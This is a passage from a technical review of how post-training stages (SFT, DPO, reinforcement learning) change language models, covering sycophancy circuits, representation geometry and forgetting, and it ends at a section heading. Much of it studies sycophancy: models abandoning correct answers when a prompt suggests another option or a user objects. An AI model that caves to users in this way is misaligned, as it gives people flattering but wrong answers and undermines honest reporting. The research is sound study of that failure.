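Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 70% and the wrong option 10%, and the cue changes these to 50% and 40%. Its susceptibility is 30 points, but it hasn't caved. Another model starts at 50% and 30%, and the cue changes these to 45% and 50%. This model has caved, even though its susceptibility is only 20 points, because the correct option started with a smaller lead.

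Yao and colleagues make a similar distinction on a logarithmic scale. They call the correct option's lead the "gap" and the amount by which a claim reduces that lead the "push". The wrong option can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap. In their tests, post-training made models' typical gap two to twenty times as large. A tuned model can therefore switch to the wrong option less often than its base model even when the push is the same.

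### A few heads carry most of the effect

Each layer of these models contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to the tokens so far and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights.

Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads that matter, replacing one head's output at the end of a cued prompt with its output from the uncued version. They ranked the heads by how many correct answers each patch restored, then patched the top eight together on other questions, although a few of the Llama questions had also been used to choose the heads. This restored 92% of the answers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, while random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. In Qwen2.5 14B, the top eight restored only 44%, so the effect was more spread out in that model.

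These heads are largely the same for all four kinds of cue. When the team chose heads in Llama and Gemma 2 9B using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth, the patch still restored 60% to 98% of answers.

The heads matter much less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions, patching them restored about 16% of changed answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama, where patching the best random set of heads restored 5%. The circuit may therefore be partly a mechanism for picking option letters.

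All of those models had been through post-training. To test whether post-training had built the mechanism, the team copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it passes on. The SFT model chose the cued option 80% of the time before the change and 81% to 82% after it. Copying the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change the behaviour. But the six heads still received their inputs from tuned layers, so the test rules out only their query and output weights as the source of the difference between the two models.

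Patching the base model shows more directly that the six heads affect answers even without post-training. When the prompt began with eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant, the Llama base model caved on many questions. Patching the six heads undid 53% of this caving, compared with an average of 2% for random sets of heads.

### The chat template as a confound

Assistants often look more sycophantic than their base models, which seems odd if the base models already have the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the test format. Researchers usually put both models' questions in a chat template, which a base model may handle badly. The table gives caving rates in each format, counting only questions that both models answered correctly without the cue.

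| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat: base | Chat: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to increase caving in the first four models. In plain text, the difference in Gemma 2 2B could be chance, and the tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama cave less than the untuned ones. Only OLMo 2 still shows an increase, and it is no longer statistically significant when the answers come from generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

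The base versions of those four models answered only 11% to 16% of the uncued questions correctly in chat format. The Llama comparison therefore uses 40 questions in chat format and 173 in plain text. Those 40 may also be unusual, because a model that always picked the same letter, for instance, would get some questions right and never change its answer to follow a cue.

Yao and colleagues also tested base models inside chat templates, but found that the template neither created nor removed the effect of a claim. One likely reason their result differs from Gupta and colleagues' is that they started the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which prompts even a base model to give a letter next. Gupta and colleagues ended their plain-text prompts with an answer marker. If their chat prompts had none, the missing marker could explain part of the template's apparent effect.

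The plain-text columns don't show that tuning makes models harder to influence, either. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models often change their answers less because their original answer starts with a larger lead, not because a claim influences them less.

### What 200 examples can do

Gupta and colleagues then asked how much SFT a base model needs before it gives in to a cue in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 generic examples from Tülu 3's SFT dataset, none containing a cue. Training took 50 steps and changed only a small set of added weights. They compared the results with Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint, which Ai2 trained from the same base on 939,000 examples.

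On questions where Meta's Instruct model had caved, the models trained on 200 generic examples chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the full SFT model. Even with 200 examples of code, the rate was 81% to 91%. Patching the eight heads found in Meta's Instruct model undid 54% to 73% of the caving in the generic runs and 37% to 58% in the code runs.

These runs used no preference data or reinforcement learning, so neither is necessary for a model to cave in chat format. The 200 examples probably didn't teach the model to be sycophantic, because the base model already caved in plain text. On a broader set of questions, it did so on 77% of those it knew, compared with 63% for the full SFT model in chat format. A short course of instruction tuning seems mainly to make an existing behaviour appear in a format the base model couldn't previously use.

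The two measures also give opposite results here, so whether SFT appears to make the model more or less sycophantic depends on which one is reported. The SFT model caved less than the base model but was more susceptible. The cue raised the wrong option's probability by an average of 47 points, compared with 31 for the base model.

The eight exchanges in the prompt produced part of the same effect without training. On 41 questions that the base model answered correctly either way, it gave in to the cue on 19 when the exchanges had user and assistant roles and on none when the same text appeared without roles. The sample is small and the team hadn't planned this comparison, but it suggests that giving the model the role of assistant matters as well as the content of the examples.

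### From DPO to the final checkpoint

Gupta and colleagues next compared each DPO checkpoint with the final checkpoint, which Ai2 trained from it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in susceptibility, in percentage points, on questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | Mild cues of varying strength | Four standard cue types | Two additional cue types | Arithmetic |
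|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +7.5 | +5.0 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +7.4 | +5.3 | +3.6 | +11.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +1.5 | +0.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| OLMo 2 32B | +3.1 | +3.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.1 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The models did not become reliably less confident on the uncued questions, so lower confidence doesn't explain the increases.

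This is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect of a cue. It does not support the usual explanation, that human raters reward agreement, because the last stage was RLVR, which used no human raters. Rewarding a model for obeying constraints in a prompt might make it give more weight to everything else in the prompt, but the study does not test that. Some of the increase could also come from further training of any kind, since the study has no control that trains the DPO checkpoint for equally long by another method.

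The 13 tests also leave out the step from SFT to DPO, where Ai2 began training on preference data. The closest comparison in the study is Zephyr, another open model, whose susceptibility rose by 4.9 points from SFT to DPO. With 100 questions, that increase was not statistically significant.

The training recipe made a larger difference than the last stage. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a base model, but Meta's version was 15 to 16 points less susceptible to answer cues than Tülu 3's final checkpoint, a larger gap than any change in the table.

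The only test without an increase was on Tülu 3 70B, where the change was −0.1 points with a margin of error of 0.2. Reinforcement learning had hardly changed this model. Relative to the size of the weights, the update was 45 times smaller than at 8B, and it altered only 1.8% of the stored parameters. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models resist the effect. Comparisons across model sizes need to report the size of the update as well as the method, because training may have changed one "RLVR" checkpoint much more than another.

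### Swapping attention between checkpoints

To see how the last stage strengthened the cue, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between the DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They ran the same prompt through both, then reran one checkpoint with the other's patterns in six middle layers. Everything else in the computation still used the checkpoint's own weights. Let $S$ be the average susceptibility. The share of the difference that the swap moved is

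$$M = \frac{S_{\text{after swap}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

If susceptibility were 20 points for the DPO checkpoint and 26 for the final checkpoint, a swap that raised the DPO checkpoint's susceptibility to 24 would give an $M$ of 0.67.

For cues in which a user suggests an answer, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tülu 3, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo 2. Changing where these layers attend was therefore enough to move most of the difference, and uncued answers stayed correct. But the tests used only 57 and 54 questions, and the differences are small in absolute terms, at about 6 points in both models in a related experiment on the same kind of cue.

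The Tülu 3 result also failed a test the team had set beforehand, which required the six chosen layers to move the difference more than twice as far as any control set of layers. Two random control sets moved it by 63% to 74%, about as much as the chosen layers. Both included layer 17, which contains one of the heads most important for caving. The team then drew 20 new control sets for each model, all excluding that layer, and every set moved the difference by less than 30%.

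The new controls make it unlikely that swapping just any six layers would have worked. But the team noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results, and tested the explanation on the same questions. Swapping layer 17 alone transferred 64% to 68% of the difference in Tülu 3, so the six middle layers are not the only place where the change can be transferred. Gupta and colleagues report that the results didn't meet thirteen of the rules they had set in advance, and acknowledge that no outside timestamp confirms when they wrote the rules.

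### When the user objects

A cue in the question tests only one form of sycophancy. In another form, a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Yao and colleagues measured both forms in 13 checkpoints, including the SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and found that they have different origins.

A claim in the prompt influenced every base model. For most sources, the order of influence was also the same in base models as in their tuned descendants. For example, a professor had more influence than a stranger known to be unreliable. This agrees with Perez and colleagues' findings on stated opinions.

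After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base did. The OLMo 2 base model is missing from this test because it stopped answering with a letter after that reply. The released versions dropped more than half of the answers they had held only loosely.

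DPO had opposite effects in the two families. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint abandoned its answers most often, so SFT alone was enough to introduce the behaviour, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again from DPO to the final checkpoint. The families differ in both base model and data, so the study can't establish why DPO's effects differed.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and refusal

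In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in broader kinds of representation. They compared base models with SFT models and with finished Instruct models, but did not examine DPO or reinforcement learning separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used Tülu 3's SFT model and Meta's Instruct model. Each can be compared with the base model they share, but comparing them with each other does not isolate the effect of the stages after SFT, because Meta's model was not trained from Tülu 3's.

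To locate factual knowledge, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped how strongly each patch affected the answer. On seven sets of statements, the base model's map correlated at 0.979 or higher with the maps of both the SFT and Instruct models.

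The maps agree a little less than the correlations suggest. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues grouped the scores into coarse steps and set every score in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences. On two of the seven sets, at least one location still differed by half the full scale.

Similar locations can also hold different representations. When Du and colleagues copied activations from a base model into its tuned version, the tuned model almost always responded as intended, but copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but had developed new ones that the base model could not use.

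They also found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. It was similar in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and a direction taken from one version could steer another. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the versions. A refusal direction taken from a tuned model worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the tuned one. Post-training therefore seems to change refusal more than truthfulness, although this design can't show how much of the change comes from preference training.

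### The geometry of each stage

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined SFT, DPO and RLVR separately. They measured how many dimensions the activations of Tülu 3.1 8B effectively occupy. This model's RLVR stage starts from Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint.

They collected the last layer's activations for many texts and found the main directions along which these vary. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variation along direction $i$, the effective rank is

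$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, and about 1.2 when one accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each.

Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. By this measure, learning from preferences with DPO resembled imitation, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues point out that DPO's loss has the same form as contrastive learning, which trains image models to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and also tends to raise effective rank. The source of the data could matter too, since only RLVR used on-policy data. RLHF combines on-policy data with preferences, so these three stages don't show whether RLHF would raise or lower effective rank.

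The fall during RLVR coincided with a change in problem-solving. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO checkpoint when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This fits the idea that RLVR concentrates a model on fewer kinds of solution, but Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and the comparison of stages covers a single training sequence.

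Activations can change without an equally visible change in the weights. *GRRR* (2026) examined 29 training steps between checkpoints, including OLMo 2 7B's step from SFT to DPO. It measured the weight matrices' singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Both SFT and reinforcement learning left these values almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behaved differently. Most of the change was in the directions, so a study that compared only the singular values could miss most of the effect of either method.

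## Imitation and reward from the same Qwen base models

Ai2 put almost all its released assistants through SFT first, so their checkpoints are mostly suited to comparing successive training stages. An often-cited study, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), found that what models learned through reinforcement learning (RL) carried over to unfamiliar rules and images, while models trained with SFT tended to memorise the training rules. But the researchers ran RL after SFT, which they still needed to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

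In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) started from two of Alibaba's base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy of each with SFT and another with GRPO, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They then tested all the models on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and everyday life.

### Scores inside and outside mathematics

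| Test | 4B base | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
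| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Both methods improved mathematics scores, RL somewhat more than SFT. On the other five tests, SFT lowered nine of the ten scores, while RL raised nine of the ten.

CommonsenseQA accounts for about three quarters of the points that Qwen2.5-7B lost across the five tests after SFT. The model's score on that test fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT, but only to 76.1 after RL. SFT lowered the other four scores by an average of 4.2 points.

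CommonsenseQA is also the test where the scores are hardest to interpret. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%, almost exactly what Qwen3-4B-Base scored. The model probably handled the test's format badly rather than lacking all common sense, since it answered 78.5% of SciQ's science questions correctly. If so, changes in how well the models handled the format may account for part of RL's rise to 50.5% and part of SFT's fall to 30.1% on the larger model.

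The choice of Qwen also calls for some caution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) discusses earlier work in which even random rewards improved mathematical reasoning, but only in Qwen models. The paper attributes this to the models already favouring correct answers to such problems, so rewarding answers at random on a narrow set of mathematics prompts can still reinforce the correct ones. Training a third model with random rewards would have shown how much of RL's gain in mathematics depended on the rewards being correct.

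### Where the SFT answers came from

According to their appendix, Shi and colleagues trained the models on the same problems, but the rest of the training data differed. They still describe the data as identical and conclude that any difference between the models must come from the training method.

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 47,000 in mathematics | The same set |
| Who wrote the answers | Qwen3-32B-Instruct, a larger model | The model in training, eight per problem |
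| Which answers counted | Correct ones only | Correct and incorrect ones |
| What the model learned from | Every token of the reasoning | Whether the final answer was right |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The SFT models learned to reproduce the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, which has several times as many parameters as they do, while the RL models learned from their own attempts. The SFT loss is largest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and another model's writing contains more of these than its own does. Some of the apparent effect of imitation could therefore come from imitating Qwen3-32B in particular.

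The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was also 50 times higher for SFT. The difference has a practical reason, since RL often becomes unstable at the rates SFT needs, but a higher rate can itself move a model further from its starting point.

Shi and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the penalty can't explain why the RL models kept their other abilities.

### How a crosscoder compares models

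Shi and colleagues used sparse crosscoders to see what had changed inside the models. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one set of features for the activations of several models. A feature is a recurring pattern in the activations, ideally with a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is checking a calculation".

The crosscoder is useful because separately trained models may encode the same thing in different directions, which makes it misleading to compare their activations number by number. It reads each model's activations for the same token and combines them into a single list of feature strengths $f$. From that list, it tries to reconstruct the activations of every model:

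$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{(i)} = \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{(i)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the activation of model $i$, $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the weights that turn activations into features, and the $b$ terms are constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $d_k^{(i)}$, called the decoder vector, is what feature $k$ contributes to the reconstruction for model $i$. Training minimises

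$$\sum_i \big\|a^{(i)} - \hat{a}^{(i)}\big\|^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k \sum_i \big\|d_k^{(i)}\big\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once, so only a few are active for any token. Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

The length of a decoder vector shows how much a model relies on a feature. Shi and colleagues add up the absolute values of its entries and compute each model's share of the total:

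$$\text{share}_k^{(i)} = \frac{\|d_k^{(i)}\|_1}{\sum_j \|d_k^{(j)}\|_1}$$

If a feature has a length of 3 in the SFT model and 1 in both the base and RL models, the SFT model's share is 0.6. A feature with the same length in all three models has a share of one third in each. When a crosscoder covers only a base model and one tuned model, the tuned model's share is 0.5 for a feature shared equally and 1 for a feature found only in the tuned model.

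The team trained its crosscoders on the middle layer's activations for 400 million tokens. Half the tokens came from general text and half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics, science and code.

### Fewer new features after RL

Most features had a share near 0.5, so both methods left much of the base model's middle layer in place. SFT also produced many features with a share above 0.8, including some close to 1. Other features had a share close to 0, so the SFT model had largely stopped using them. The RL models had few features at either extreme. A crosscoder covering all three models showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

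Another method supports the finding that RL changes representations less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT and RL models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. It measured which Wikipedia paragraphs each model represented as similar, and compared the pattern with the base model's. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56.

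Neither result shows that reward itself preserves representations, since the SFT models in both studies learned from other models' answers. The crosscoder may also make the new features look more exclusive to the SFT model than they are. Its loss penalizes every decoder vector, so shrinking a small contribution to zero can give a lower loss than representing it. A feature that exists weakly in the base model could then look as though SFT had created it.

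Shi and colleagues also examined how features developed by saving five checkpoints during each run, training a separate crosscoder for each, and listing the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. Many of the same features stayed on the SFT lists from early in training, whereas the RL lists for neighbouring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end.

Shi and colleagues interpret this as SFT settling early while RL keeps reorganising its features. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the number of new features. They warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn different features, so feature 2026 in one need not match feature 2026 in another. The large overlap in SFT suggests that some features did correspond across checkpoints. But RL models have few distinctive features, so many candidates for their top 50 may be nearly tied, and small differences between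 crosscoders could change the list even if the model had barely changed.

### Switching the features off and on

The next experiment tested whether particular features explain RL's gains outside mathematics. For each of the five non-mathematical tests, the team took the questions the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the last token of those questions, and kept those that stood out on all five tests. This left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model.

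They then set these features to zero in the RL model and, separately, to a high fixed value in the base model. The table gives the resulting percentage-point changes in accuracy on the selected questions. The team hadn't used LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Test | 4B RL, features off | 4B base, features on | 7B RL, features off | 7B base, features on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
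| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these features control generalisation, and that the base model has the necessary knowledge but doesn't normally use it. The changes are large, but the test used only questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model had answered incorrectly, so the RL model could only get worse and the base model could only improve.

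Even scrambling the base model's choices at random would help on these questions. With four options, random answers would be right about a quarter of the time, close to the gains on LogiQA. With PIQA's two options, they would be right half the time, more than either model gained. The SciQ results are harder to explain this way, especially the 55.6-point gain. The study reports no test with an equal number of random features, and it doesn't show how many correct answers the base model would lose with the chosen features on.

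The interventions also compare the RL model only with the base model, so they could help explain what RL gained but not why SFT did worse. To explain that, the team would need to show that SFT weakened these features or failed to strengthen them, and that restoring them in the SFT model brought its scores back.

### A closer match on OLMo 2

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) tried to compare the two methods under more closely matched conditions. They trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct on school-level mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT, keeping the problems, prompt format, batch size, random seed and learning rate schedule the same where they could.

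The answers still differed, because the SFT model learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Limited memory meant that RL answers could have at most 1,500 tokens, while an SFT prompt and answer together could use the model's full limit of 4,096. The learning rates again differed by a factor of about 50. Rajani and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by raising the RL rate tenfold and restricting each update more strongly, but the resulting model did worse than the one they had started from.

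Their results resemble those of Shi and colleagues, though the effects were smaller. RL slightly raised scores on MATH-500 and slightly lowered them on GSM8K, and SFT had larger effects in both directions. SFT also lowered scores more than RL did on most knowledge tests, though not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The KL divergence from the starting model rose quickly during SFT and then levelled off, while during RL it rose slowly and stayed much lower.

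The largest changes under both methods were to the query and key weights, which determine where attention heads attend. SFT made larger changes throughout, including in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, which earlier studies had linked to stored facts. Those changes were a possible cause of the lost knowledge, so Rajani and colleagues repeated SFT with some of those blocks frozen. The GPQA score rose above the starting model's, but scores on most other tests were poor. Training only the query and key weights didn't work either. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

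OLMo 2 7B Instruct had already been through RLVR, so more RL of a similar kind might change it less than it would change a model with no previous RL. The study is a parallel comparison, but it doesn't start from a base model.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

The studies by Shi and Rajani both change the training objective and the source of the answers at the same time. The source may matter more than the objective. RL may preserve old abilities because it trains on answers the current model already gives, whatever the exact loss.

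To account for the learning rate, Shenfeld and colleagues first trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with learning rates from $1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for RL. For each method, they plotted the best score on older tests at each level of success on the new task. RL improved on the new task with almost no loss on the older tests, whereas SFT's scores on them fell as it improved on the new task. SFT's usual higher learning rate therefore does not fully explain the difference between the methods.

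They propose that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point $\pi_0$ on the new task, measured by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

This version of the divergence averages over the starting model's answers rather than the new model's. Surprisingly, it is supposed to predict losses on old tasks using only prompts from the new one.

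Shenfeld and colleagues make a related claim, which they call RL's Razor. Many different models can solve a task perfectly, and RL tends to find one close to the starting model. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the closest to the starting model's keeps its correct answers in their existing proportions and drops the rest. When each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0, each RL step moves the model towards that distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated steps lead to the nearest perfect solution, under mathematical conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

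### An ideal dataset for SFT

If distance matters more than the method, SFT on the right answers should forget as little as RL. Calculating those answers exactly is difficult when training a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task where they could do it.

A small network was trained to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then fine-tuned only on whether a digit was even or odd, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and tested on how well it still recognised clothing.

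Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and spreads the other 10% over the odd labels. The closest perfect solution gives each even label 20%. Its KL divergence from the starting network, averaged over the new network's answers, is 0.11. A network that always answers "0" is also perfect, but its divergence is 1.71.

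One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used two labels for each group. A third, the ideal dataset, took its labels from the closest perfect solution. SFT on the ideal dataset preserved more clothing recognition than RL did, while SFT on the arbitrary labels preserved less. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. In this task, the choice of SFT labels could change which method performed better.

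On the image task, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights or activations had changed. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. Lambert's textbook quotes the 96% as a result across kinds of SFT and RL, but it comes from the image task. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran the test with the ideal dataset only on that task.

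### The same loss with different answers

Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models on the chemistry task in four ways to distinguish the effect of the answers' source from the effect of using wrong answers.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| A fixed set from other models | SFT | SimPO |

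1–0 REINFORCE amounts to rejection fine-tuning on answers that the model constantly regenerates during training. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO. Models trained with the two methods in the top row forgot little and stayed close to the starting model, while SimPO produced results much like those of SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore mattered less than learning from the model's current answers. This contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who attributed the difference to RL's use of negative examples.

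Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with different models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen assistants on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle) and measured the average change on tests of other abilities. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the table lists the gain on the target task, then the average change on the other tests, both in percentage points.

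| Target task | SFT on a teacher's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |

Unlike GRPO, REINFORCE doesn't compare answers to the same prompt. It learned less than GRPO in all three tasks but kept most of the protection against forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

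Some of these losses may not reflect lost knowledge. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL. The SFT model may have started to treat every request like a puzzle. Chen and colleagues also cite studies in which a careful prompt or a little retraining restored forgotten abilities. The same could be true of Qwen2.5-7B's 47-point fall on CommonsenseQA.

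### Own answers go out of date

SFT can cause forgetting even when a model trains on its own answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model and ran SFT on the correct ones. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU this way, its other scores fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the teacher's answers and 0.3 after RL.

This result fits poorly with the theory behind RL's Razor. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the starting model's correct answers gives, of all the distributions that are always correct, the one closest to that model, so these answers should have made an almost ideal dataset. But a dataset contains only a few samples from that distribution, and training on the same five answers for two passes can pull the model towards those exact texts much more than matching the distribution requires.

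When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or beat the accuracy it had reached with the teacher's answers, and the models forgot little or nothing. So it helps to train on the current model's own answers, though they don't have to be regenerated at every step.

Chen and colleagues found weaker support for KL divergence as the cause. Across their models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. That figure may understate the link because the tasks have very different scales. SFT models moved by about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown but by only 3 to 61 on the other two tasks. Even within one task, a larger shift did not always come with more forgetting. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, training on the teacher's answers moved the model three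 times as far as training on its own answers, yet caused slightly less forgetting.

Some researchers try to improve SFT by choosing better data without making it on-policy. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing SFT's disadvantage in models that handle images and text by filtering the training examples.

On-policy training still has difficulty with answers the model rarely produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A reward that gives partial credit can avoid this problem, unlike one that checks only the final result.

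### From correct answers to human preferences

All these comparisons used rewards for outcomes that a program could check, so they compare SFT with RLVR and apply to RLHF only by analogy. PPO in RLHF also trains on the current model's answers, which is a reason to expect some of the same protection.

But the argument for RL's Razor relies on a reward with only two values. Once every answer is correct, such a reward provides no incentive for further change. A reward model can always score one acceptable answer above another, so training with it can keep moving the model away from where it started.

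The InstructGPT results suggest that the protection against forgetting can fail. On SQuAD, PPO without pretraining text lost far more performance than SFT did, despite its on-policy answers and KL penalty. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean counterexample, but RLVR's good record on forgetting does not necessarily extend to RLHF.

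## What a fair comparison would need

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of reinforcement learning from human preferences. The table shows what the two models had in common in each of seven comparisons.

| Comparison | Same base | Same training prompts | Same answers | Order | Equal compute | Equal change in behaviour | Same test format | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
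| InstructGPT: SFT and PPO | Yes | No | No | Sequential | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| LIMA and text-davinci-003 | No | No | No | Separate models | Unknown | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues, summaries: SFT and PPO | Yes | Similar | No | Sequential | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 2: SFT and final model | Yes | No | No | Sequential | No | No | Yes | No |
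| Gupta and colleagues: DPO and final model | Yes | No | No | Sequential | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shi and colleagues: SFT and RL | Yes | Yes | No | Parallel | No | No | Yes | No |

Shi and colleagues trained models with both methods in parallel on the same prompts, but rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Ouyang's and Kirk's studies used human preferences, but ran RLHF after SFT and gave it much more training. A fair test would combine the parallel design with human preferences, and add runs that separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

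### Six arms from one checkpoint

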